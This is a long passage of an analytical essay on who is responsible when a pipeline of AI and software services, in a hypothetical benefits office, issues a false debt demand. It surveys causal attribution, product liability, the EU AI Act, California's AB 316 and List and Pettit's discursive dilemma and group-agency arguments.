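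The limit on foresight is open to doubt, because the proof does not seem to allow for highly probable outcomes. An outcome that happens 99 per cent of the time is easy to foresee, however independently the machines behave. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found a perfectly sharp transition at the threshold, but this result was guaranteed because they computed the unassigned remainder from the same inequality that defines the threshold. They say that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency.

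The theorem does not apply to the benefits office, because its services turn documents into letters without reacting to what the clerk or the claimant does. Tibebu and Shemtaga give a similar example, in which officials review the work of four AI systems but give them no feedback in the same decision cycle, and they conclude that the theorem does not apply however autonomous the systems are. There would be a feedback loop if the estimator's vendor began to adjust its product based on the debts people had paid. Even then, an estimator that follows a fixed formula approved by its owner has an autonomy of about 0, far below any threshold.

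Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that one-way systems are always governable, meaning that some division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. Their argument requires the parties' foresight to add up to at least 1, which they derive from the idea that individual causes exhaust the total responsibility. That comes close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose that each of the seven parties in the office could have foreseen a 10 per cent chance that a given letter would be false. Their shares can then add up to at most 0.7, which leaves at least 30 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. The axioms conflict in this case only because nobody had a good reason to expect the error, even though the system has no loops or autonomy.

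### Who ought to have prevented it

Even with a full set of causal scores for the warehouse worker's letter, the office would not know whom to hold to account. The matcher's yearly total, the letter's wording and the clerk's screen each have a degree of 1, as does anything else that would have stopped the demand if changed, so the investigator could extend the list almost indefinitely. Most people would leave out the warehouse, whose closure was also decisive, because it had no duty to calculate anyone's benefits correctly. In doing so, they already rely on a view about duties.

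Audita makes that view explicit, because it finds a party culpable only if the party broke a duty registered in advance. To test how much the duties matter, Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct. The findings about culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

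If the existing specifications were the only duties in the office, Audita would report that several services caused the false demand and that none breached its duties. Du and Chen prove that some gap of this kind is unavoidable. If parties who follow all their duties can still make honest errors, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who complied and identify every wrong output that did harm.

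Du and Chen also exclude harms that build up without a definite event, so Audita could examine 10,000 letters one at a time and never check whether the office pursues too many innocent people overall.

The integrator and the office each say the other had the duty to test the whole system. Which of them had that duty determines who was in breach, but it doesn't change the causal scores.

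## Legal rules that decide who must answer

A court can make someone answer for the false demand without deciding whether the integrator or the office should have tested the whole system. Many legal rules assign a duty to whoever holds an easily identified position, such as the body that issued a decision or the firm that sold a finished product. Courts then consider blame later or not at all. The rules differ in which positions they use and which kinds of harm they cover, and the second difference matters more to the warehouse worker.

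### Getting the demand withdrawn

She first needs the office to withdraw the demand, which she can seek under public law, the law that governs official decisions. In most legal systems she can ask the office to reconsider, appeal to a tribunal or ask a court to set the decision aside. The tribunal decides whether the law and the evidence support the debt. Showing that the estimator met its specification doesn't help the office, because the office issued the demand and has to show that she was overpaid.

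In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had calculated by averaging her yearly income. The government conceded, and the Federal Court declared the demand invalid because the averaged figures could not establish a debt. The court did not need to find out who had designed the calculation to reach that decision.

This remedy cancels a debt but usually pays nothing for the harm the demand did in the meantime. It also depends on people knowing they can appeal, and some who owe nothing will simply pay. Former Robodebt claimants who wanted compensation as well as refunds brought a separate class action, which the government settled. Many countries restrict claims for damages against public bodies, so a claimant who wants compensation may also seek it from the firms that supplied the software.

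### The American rule for component parts

Product liability law makes businesses pay for harm done by defective products. Much of it is strict, meaning that the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The philosopher Luciano Floridi drew on strict liability for his idea of faultless responsibility.

When a product consists of parts from several firms, American courts generally apply the component parts doctrine. The best-known version is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A restatement binds a state's courts only if they adopt it. When a federal appeals court asked whether Tennessee had such a doctrine, the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 as an accurate description of it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries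 Corporation* (2001).

The assembler of a finished product is liable for its defects, including defects that come from a part. The supplier of a part is liable in only two situations, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction that quotes the state's supreme court:

1. The part was itself defective and caused the injury.
2. The supplier took part in integrating it into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury.

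*Component Suppliers*, a commentary by the law firm Thompson Coe, explains that in the second situation the Restatement requires the supplier to have participated "substantially" in the integration. The supplier of a sound part also has no general duty to warn about the dangers of the finished product, according to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the *Florida Bar Journal*.

Under this doctrine, therefore, the assembler is fairly clearly liable when sound parts combine badly, as in the accidents that Leveson describes. This is sensible in most industries. A company that makes valves cannot employ an expert on every machine that contains its valves, and the company that builds the machine is better placed to discover how its parts interact.

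In the benefits office, the assembler is the integrator. The document reader, the matcher and the letter writer seem to be sound parts, and their vendors sold them as standard products, so neither situation applies to them. The estimator is a harder case because California counts a missing warning as a kind of defect in a part. A claimant could argue that an estimator with no prominent warning about uneven earnings is defective in itself. Its vendor would reply that the specification prescribes division by 26 and that any competent buyer can see the consequences.

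The vendor's liability might also depend on how closely it worked with its customer. Under a comment on section 5, which the Tennessee court endorsed as a guide, a supplier participates substantially if it helps redesign the finished product to accept its part, or plays a large role in deciding which part suits the product best. Technical advice alone is not enough. The vendor therefore takes a small legal risk if it helps the integrator decide what "income" should mean, and almost none if it ships the estimator without asking questions. The rule thus slightly discourages questions that might have prevented the false demands.

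The warehouse worker's product liability claim would probably fail for two other reasons. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Product liability also generally covers only injury to people and damage to property, and her loss is purely financial. To recover it, she would need a different claim, such as negligence, which would require her to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it.

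### When one party cannot pay

A right to compensation from the integrator is worth little if the integrator has no money. Suppose some claimants win a negligence case, and the court sets their loss at $100,000 and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the integrator, 30 per cent to the office and 20 per cent to the estimator's vendor. The integrator then goes bankrupt and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The claimants receive $30,000 from the office and $20,000 from the vendor, and they never recover the other $50,000.

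Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole amount, although the claimants can't collect more than $100,000 in total. They may demand all of it from the office or all of it from the vendor. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other, and the result depends on how the law treats the bankrupt party's share:

| Rule | Claimants receive | Office bears | Vendor bears |
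|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided 3:2 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several, office pays and recovers only the vendor's own share | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several, vendor pays and recovers only the office's own share | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

American states differ in which rule they use, and many mix the two. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and distress. Some other states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold. If the threshold were 50 per cent, only the bankrupt integrator would reach it in this case.

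The last row of the table illustrates the usual complaint against joint and several liability. A vendor with a fifth of the fault pays $70,000, and if it is a small firm, it may go bankrupt too. Several liability avoids this, but it leaves faultless claimants to bear half of the loss. It seems fairer for the loss to fall on parties that contributed to it, especially since they, unlike the claimants, could have checked the integrator's finances or insurance beforehand.

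Joint and several liability also lets claimants collect without waiting for the many suppliers to settle their shares, which may take years. It protects claimants too when a supplier tries to reduce its share by adding other contributors to the case. Under several liability, claimants lose the share of any added party that is bankrupt or out of reach, whereas joint and several liability lets them collect everything from any one defendant that can pay.

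### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with joint and several liability. It also states that software is a product, a point on which American courts disagree. This applies however a firm supplies the software, including as a cloud service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

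The manufacturer of a finished product is liable if the product is defective, even if the defect comes from a component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective, unless it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. When components that are not defective combine into a defective product, liability therefore falls on the firm that designed the combination, much as it does under the American doctrine.

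Since liability is strict, a firm may have to pay even if its engineers tested the product carefully and nobody is to blame. The firm escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is much harder than proving that its own staff were careful.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. That would make it harder for the estimator's vendor to rely on a test of the estimator alone. The estimator takes a yearly income as its input, so its vendor could easily foresee that customers would connect it to a database of yearly incomes.

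Because suppliers hold most of the evidence, the directive makes a claimant's case easier to prove. A court can order a defendant to disclose its evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules. According to the recitals (the explanatory passages at the front of the directive), in the version released by the Council of the European Union, a product breaks these rules if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals add that a claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

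None of this gets the warehouse worker her $5,200, because the directive compensates only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, with some exceptions;
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

A false debt is not on the list. A claimant who developed severe depression after receiving a false demand would have a better case, and could also claim earnings lost to the illness. He could sue the integrator as the manufacturer, and might be able to sue the office too, since the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. But he would have to persuade the court that a program that miscalculates debts lacks the "safety" people are entitled to expect, and a court might well find that strange. Both claimants could still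 rely on national law on negligence and official decisions. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made causation easier to prove in some fault-based claims.

As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither covered a product that went on sale on 9 December. A correction published on 7 May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". If the office put its system into service before 9 December 2026, the old 1985 directive still applies to it.

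Member states must pass their own laws to implement the directive, and many have been slow. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve states had started, and the other thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the law lets courts order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not parties to the case. This could be very useful in claims against a chain of firms. However, such a supplier may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its failure to disclose does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

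In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that proposes treating software and AI systems as products too.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. It relies on regulators and fines and gives injured people no right to compensation, but it names a party that must examine the whole system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe three main roles. The provider of a general-purpose model trains a model that can do many tasks. The provider of an AI system supplies an application, often one built on such a model. The third role is the deployer.

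Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the office's pipeline as a whole is probably high-risk. The estimator might not count as an AI system on its own, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and the estimator only follows a formula. Regulators who looked at each service separately could therefore miss the estimator, which contributed most to the false debts.

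Article 25 deals with firms that change roles. A distributor, a deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system, although contracts may allocate the duties differently;
- modifies the system substantially, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

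In the third case, the original provider must help the new one. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Union adopted in June 2026, spells out this duty. The original provider must provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing.

Component suppliers have a duty too. Under the text adopted in 2024, a supplier of tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts most components that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. In the benefits office, the Act would probably assign these roles:

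| Party | Likely role | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model supplier | Provider of a general-purpose model | Inform firms that build on the model about its abilities and limits |
| The three vendors | Component suppliers | Agree in writing what information and help they will give |
| Integrator | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage its risks, test it, document it and enable it to keep logs |
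| Office | Deployer, and possibly provider | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system |
| Clerk | None of her own | None under the Act |

This is much better than the contracts in the example, which named no owner. The integrator could no longer say that its job was only to move data between services. The clerk is better off too, because the office must give the people who oversee the system the training and authority they need, and the provider must design the system so that they can interpret its output. A list of names and amounts would hardly meet either requirement.

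But the integrator and the office could still argue about which of them is the provider. A public authority counts as the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The office commissioned this system, so the answer might depend on a detail such as whose name appears on the login screen.

These duties also start later than the original text provided. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under other European safety laws.

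The original provider can also avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A large supplier can do this with one sentence in its standard terms. The Commission has been stricter on the related question of when a general-purpose system is itself high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a bare disclaimer would not count if the supplier's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

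### California's AB 316

California has taken a narrower approach. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

Air Canada had tried something like this argument in a Canadian case. A chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about fares after a death in his family. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected that idea and awarded the customer compensation. Labour unions supported the Californian bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed it.

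AB 316, now in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows defendants to present other evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of anyone else. It does not create a new right to compensation or decide who owes what.

The statute deals with firms that blame the machine, so it would make almost no difference in the benefits office. None of the seven parties claims that the software acted by itself. They mostly blame one another, and the statute still allows those excuses.

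In Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, lawyers advise companies to check vendors, document how they use the AI system, and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts. The first two steps are likely to make systems safer. The third might also help, but it may only move the cost to the firm with the least power to refuse.

### Components chosen at run time

The integrator in the example chose four services and fixed their order, and anyone can find out which services they were. In newer systems, an AI agent may make this choice while it works. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes agents that break a request into subtasks and delegate them to specialist agents, often from other companies, so that no human has chosen the combination. She argues that the law still assumes a single system that a human authorised and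 whose developer a claimant can identify.

Suppose the office replaces its fixed orchestrator with an agent that hires an estimator from an online marketplace each morning. On Monday the agent chooses a cheap estimator that averages yearly income. On Tuesday that estimator is busy, so the agent chooses another, which reads the dates on payslips. The warehouse worker's case comes up on Monday and results in a demand for $5,200, although on Tuesday it would have resulted in no demand.

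Srinivasan identifies three difficulties for a court:

- The component parts doctrine assumes that somebody selected the parts. The court would have to decide whether the agent's developer is the assembler of a product whose parts it never specified.
- An employer is liable for what its employees do at work because it authorised them to act. That chain of authority breaks when one company's agent hires another company's agent by itself.
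- Claimants could sue all the developers together, but they would need to show what each one contributed, and most of these systems keep no record of what passed between the agents.

The first two difficulties may be smaller than she suggests. A builder who lets a foreman choose the subcontractors has still agreed to supply the house. Similarly, somebody chose to install an agent that could hire estimators, and set which marketplace it could use and how much it could spend. These are human decisions, though more general ones than choosing a particular estimator.

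The European directive gives this view some support. A manufacturer counts as controlling a component if it consents to another firm integrating or supplying it. In an example from the Council of the European Union text, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video application, but the buyer has to download the application from another company. If the application is defective, both companies are liable. Under the same text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that results. But the television manufacturer knew which application it was advertising. Courts will have to settle whether a general permission to use any suitable tool counts as consent to each one.

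Srinivasan also complains that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the autonomy defence when several companies' systems interact. This seems mistaken, since the statute bars the defence for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. It leaves open how to divide liability between those defendants.

Srinivasan rightly regards the third difficulty as the most important. If nobody recorded which estimator the agent hired on Monday, the claimant may not know whom to sue.

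The AI Act has a related gap because its duties depend on recognisable roles. A firm that rents out a fixed-formula estimator online doesn't provide a general-purpose model or deploy an AI system, and it may not provide an AI system either. The Act reaches such a firm mainly through its written agreement with the provider of the whole system. An agent that finds a tool and uses it a second later has probably accepted standard terms, but it has not negotiated for documentation or access for testing.

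Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act is built on three tacit assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that the roles are clear. Agents make all three less reliable. A model's provider cannot anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools, so Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules that rely on disclosure by providers do not deal adequately with fragmented responsibility.

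### Proposed remedies and their costs

Srinivasan proposes three changes. Regulators should require a log entry at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Every agent should have a verifiable identity that connects it to a developer. Legislators should specify how to divide liability when agents from several companies combine without a human decision. She suggests joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

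Some of the technology already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, has published conventions for tracing an agent's actions and tool use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, with identity as a core priority. Srinivasan thinks the main thing missing is a legal duty to use such technology.

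The case for logging is strong for the agent that hires estimators, because one line in a log would show which estimator handled the warehouse worker's case, and there might be no other way to find out. A log would add much less in the original office, where everyone already knows which four services ran.

Logging also creates a security risk, because the messages in a benefits system contain payslips and wages, and a complete log would be another copy that someone could steal. The expense would fall hardest on small suppliers, because secure logging costs a firm of three people almost as much to set up as it costs a large firm. Legislators could reduce this burden by placing the duty to log on whoever operates the orchestrator, which already handles every message it sends and receives. Small suppliers would then need only a verifiable identity. The log would be incomplete if the hired estimator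 passed the work to a fourth company, because that handoff would not go through the orchestrator.

Liability rules raise the same concern about small suppliers. A vendor with 20 per cent of the fault needs insurance if it may have to pay $70,000 of a $100,000 loss. A developer that expects to answer for every supplier may deal only with large, well-insured ones. The European directive allows a manufacturer that integrates a small company's software to agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that company. European rules define a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. But the injured person can still sue the small company directly, and the company must persuade its customer to grant the waiver.

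Large suppliers can use their greater bargaining power to shift risk onto the firms that use their products. The directive does not allow a contract to limit an injured person's rights, but it leaves the final division of costs between firms mostly to national law and their contracts. The base-model supplier could require everyone who uses its model to reimburse it for any claim, and an integrator with 20 employees would probably have to accept or find another supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have sometimes made their users responsible for managing risk, even where the users had little practical control. The claimant is paid whichever firm bears the cost, unless that firm goes bankrupt first. But a supplier that has passed the cost to another firm has less reason to make its product safer.

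The presumption against the orchestrator's developer would at least give claimants one firm to start with, and that firm is usually a reasonable choice. It decides which suppliers its software may use, and it can keep the logs and buy insurance for the whole system. In the benefits office example, the firm is the integrator, which could have found the problem with three days of testing.

The effect of the presumption depends on what the developer must prove to rebut it. Allowing the developer to rebut it by identifying a defective component would often be fair, since the claimant would then have another defendant. But if the developer only had to show that its own program had worked as designed, the presumption would fail where claimants most need it. The integrator could show that its orchestrator ran the four services in the right order and passed on every figure correctly, and the warehouse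 worker would again have nobody to sue.

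## Whether the whole must be an agent to be coherent and answerable

A firm that has to answer for the office's demands will struggle to defend a decision that contradicts itself, and services that are each consistent can together produce one. Suppose that after the first complaints the office buys three eligibility checkers from three vendors. Each checker reads a claimant's file and judges whether she was a resident, whether her income was below $1,400 a fortnight, the limit at which the benefit falls to zero, and whether she was eligible. All three apply the rule that a person is eligible if and only if she meets both conditions. The orchestrator takes a majority vote on each question.

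One claimant received $600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, $7,800 in all. During that time she spent two months abroad, and her brother sent her money. Checker B counts the money as income, which takes her over the limit, and checker C concludes that the trip ended her residence:

| | Resident | Income below the limit | Eligible if and only if both | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
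| Checker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each checker's answers are consistent, but the majority answers affirm both conditions and the rule while denying the conclusion that follows from them. She would receive a letter stating that she is a resident with a low enough income, and that she must repay $7,800 because she was not eligible.

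The votes of Duijf and Van De Putte's interview committee followed a pattern that legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

The pattern need not be rare. Suppose that each checker is right about each condition 90 per cent of the time and that all errors are independent. For an eligible claimant, the majority votes contradict each other when one checker gets both conditions right and the other two each get a different condition wrong. This happens in about 4 per cent of cases (6 × 0.81 × 0.09 × 0.09), or about eight in every 200 eligible claimants. If the checkers are right 98 per cent of the time, it happens to about one eligible claimant in 450.

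### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that no other way of counting the votes would fix this, given three conditions that most people would expect of a fair vote:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
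- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.

A set of judgments is rational here if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It is complete if it accepts either a proposition or its negation on every question, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts everything on the agenda that follows from the rest. The theorem covers any group of two or more that judges two separate propositions and whether both are true. No procedure that meets the theorem's three conditions always gives such a group a rational set of judgments.

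The proof is short for three checkers. In the table, "resident", "income below the limit" and "not eligible" each have two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters counts, and systematicity means that propositions with equal support must be treated the same way. The group therefore has to accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, including "not eligible", it must accept "eligible" to be complete. But "eligible" implies "resident", which the group has rejected.

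The theorem does not show how often a contradiction will occur. It also assumes that members never contradict themselves, which List and Pettit admit is rare in practice. They point out that this assumption makes the result stronger, since less consistent members can only add to the problem. Checkers built on language models may well be less consistent.

### What the escapes give the claimant

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions or by settling for less than full rationality. The claimant's debt depends on which escape the office chooses:

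| Procedure | Finding | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two conditions and derive eligibility | Eligible | None |
| Vote on eligibility, then residence, and derive income | Not eligible, because her income is too high | $7,800 |
| Vote on eligibility, then income, and derive residence | Not eligible, because she is not a resident | $7,800 |
| Let checker A decide | Eligible | None |
| Let checker B decide | Not eligible, because her income is too high | $7,800 |
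| Let checker C decide | Not eligible, because she is not a resident | $7,800 |
| Require all three to agree | No finding | None, unless a caseworker decides otherwise |

The top three procedures give up systematicity by fixing an order of priority among the questions. The most familiar one derives the conclusion from votes on the conditions. The other two keep the majority's answer on her eligibility but overrule its answer on one condition, so the office would give her a reason that two of its three checkers reject.

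If each checker is right 90 per cent of the time, voting on the conditions clears about 94.5 per cent of eligible people, while voting directly on eligibility clears about 90.5 per cent. Voting on the conditions also wrongly clears slightly more of the people who meet only one condition, about 2.7 per cent compared with 2.3 per cent. On these invented figures, the office should vote on the conditions unless it considers a missed overpayment far worse than a false demand.

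List and Pettit warn that nothing marks some propositions as premises and others as conclusions, and that people often disagree about which to settle first. The office has an advantage here because the benefit law defines eligibility by the two conditions. A firm that combines services to decide whether a customer is "trustworthy" might have no such definition.

Letting one checker decide gives up anonymity. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which one member decides only when the votes conflict and the others can appeal. In the office, that member could be a caseworker, who would see about eight of every 200 eligible people.

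A group that requires a large majority gives up completeness. List showed that a group answering k questions stays consistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. With three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so all three checkers would have to agree. List and Pettit expect most groups with such a rule to get very little done. The office could manage better than most, because a missing finding only means that no letter goes out. But checkers that are right 90 per cent of the time would reach no finding on eligibility for nearly half of eligible claimants, and caseworkers would have to read those files.

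A group may also avoid the problem if its members' views become more alike. Majority voting avoids it when an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. People might bring their views into this pattern by talking. The vendors could probably make their checkers agree more by building them on the same model, but the checkers would then make the same mistakes.

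### From coherence to agency

Someone has to choose one of these procedures and keep to it. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group that does this over time becomes an agent in its own right.

Pettit's argument starts with the group's purpose. To pursue it, members have to make judgments together about what to do, and as these accumulate, they will sooner or later commit the group to an answer on a new question. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September it votes on other spending. Even if every member's views are consistent, the majority votes may together call for spending more on everything without raising taxes. A party that let such votes stand would be ridiculed. To be effective and credible, it must sometimes follow its earlier judgments instead of the current majority.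 It may also revise an earlier judgment, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on its commitments.

Pettit thinks a group that disciplines itself in this way has a mind distinct from its members' minds, and he describes such groups as persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". In one of his examples, three workers who own their company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, but each worker doubts a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the company decides by majority vote on each condition, it will form an intention that none of its members has. Pettit sees nothing mysterious in this, because the members' judgments and their procedure fully determine the company's judgments.

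He counts them as persons because they stand by what they have said and accept criticism when they fail to live up to it. Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending, but nobody can fairly accuse the public of inconsistency because, unlike a party, it has never undertaken to be consistent.

A pipeline can build up a record too. In March the checkers might find that a claimant applying for help with rent is a resident, and in September they might find that she was not a resident in March. The orchestrator could prevent this with a rule that an earlier finding stands unless a newer document contradicts it. Such a rule probably does not make the pipeline an agent. Pettit considers the objection that something may behave like an agent only because somebody has rigged it in advance. He dismisses it for groups because the members themselves form the group's judgments.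 The objection is harder to dismiss for a pipeline, whose consistency comes entirely from a rule the integrator wrote.

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, distinguishes two readings of Pettit's claim that groups are bound to be rational. On the explanatory reading, social science needs group minds in its explanations. Roth finds this weak because other explanations are available, just as nobody credits a puppet with a mind when a puppeteer can explain what it does. On the practical reading, people who share a purpose and want to achieve it have to make the group's judgments consistent. Roth thinks this fits Pettit's examples better, but it requires participants who understand what they are doing together and why. The office's managers have that understanding, but the document reader and the estimator do not, so on this reading Pettit's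 argument applies to the people who run the pipeline and not to the pipeline.

### Drexler's objection and the fixed rule

Drexler argues against the idea that a system of capable AI agents must amount to one agent, and calls the case for it "extraordinarily weak". Part of that case rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem can make it seem that any well-built AI system is pursuing a goal of its own.

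Drexler replies that the theorem requires very little. A system satisfies its conditions if it never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. Several rational agents also do not together form a single rational agent. There is no standard way to combine their utilities, and they may reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

Drexler also points out that someone dealing with a set of services can consult one and then ask its competitor, and that treating the set as a single agent ignores this possibility. The office could benefit from this option. Since the three checkers don't share a purpose, their disagreement about the claimant's trip and her brother's money is a useful warning that a person should read the file.

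Drexler seems right about utility functions, but Pettit's group agents don't need to maximise one. They need only a purpose, some judgments and the discipline to keep them consistent, so a company could be a group agent in Pettit's sense without being a maximiser in Drexler's. The structural point doesn't settle the matter either, because a customer can ask a company's lawyers about something its sales staff said, and the company is still a single party to the contract.

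Drexler expects unintended and perverse interactions among services to be routine. His argument does not explain how a system that is not an agent could keep its judgments consistent.

For the three checkers, a few lines of code in the orchestrator are enough for coherence. The code takes the majority finding on residence and on income and works out eligibility from them, so the results never contradict each other. Nobody has to consider the whole task while the program runs. A system can therefore be coherent on a fixed list of questions without an agent. It can also be coherent over time if someone writes a rule for conflicts with earlier findings, although such a rule will repeat an earlier mistake until someone notices.

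The harder problem is that coherent judgments can still do harm. The services that produced the warehouse worker's false debt gave consistent judgments, but none of them had to check whether she was working in the fortnights when she claimed benefits. List and Pettit's theorem takes the list of questions as given, and a fixed rule can only keep the answers to those questions consistent. To add a missing question, someone must compare the results with what the office is supposed to achieve and change the procedure when they diverge. Pettit expects a group agent to do this monitoring, but the benefits office could do it, perhaps once a month, without turning the pipeline into an agent.

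### Pettit's conditions for responsibility

Monitoring also matters for whether a group is to blame. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argued that any agent, human or corporate, is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- It faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options by those standards.
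- It has the control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

The bare pipeline, made up of the four original services and the fixed orchestrator, does not meet Pettit's conditions. Its output can be good or bad for claimants, but no part of it compares sending a letter with withholding it, or represents that a false demand is wrong. Adding a language model could change this a little. A model that read each file might well write that a demand looked unfair, which would be something like the judgment Pettit requires. But if the orchestrator sent the letter anyway, the system would still lack control.

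The office meets the conditions much better. It chose to send demands based on an estimate. It also had the evidence, though its purchasing staff held half and its counter staff held the other half. That division may excuse each employee, but it is a poor excuse for the office, which could have asked the two departments to share what they knew. The office also had control, since it could have ordered a test or stopped the system.

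An office can act only through its staff, so if the clerk controls whether a letter goes out, nothing seems to be left for the office to control. Pettit answers this difficulty with the example of a flask that breaks when the water sealed inside it boils. One molecule may deliver the blow that cracks the glass. But the boiling also explains the break, because it made it almost certain that some molecule would do so. Similarly, the office arranged matters so that someone would release the letters. If the clerk had been ill, a colleague would have done it.

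Pettit used the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open, killing almost 200 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company and several employees collapsed in 1990. Under English law at the time, a company was guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty. Parliament changed this in 2007, and an English court can now consider how a company's senior managers organised its work.

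More recently, Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* puts the argument as a syllogism. Corporations are conversable agents, conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions, and therefore corporations are fit to be held responsible for theirs. A conversable agent is roughly one that others can question and that stands by its answers. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individual members, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

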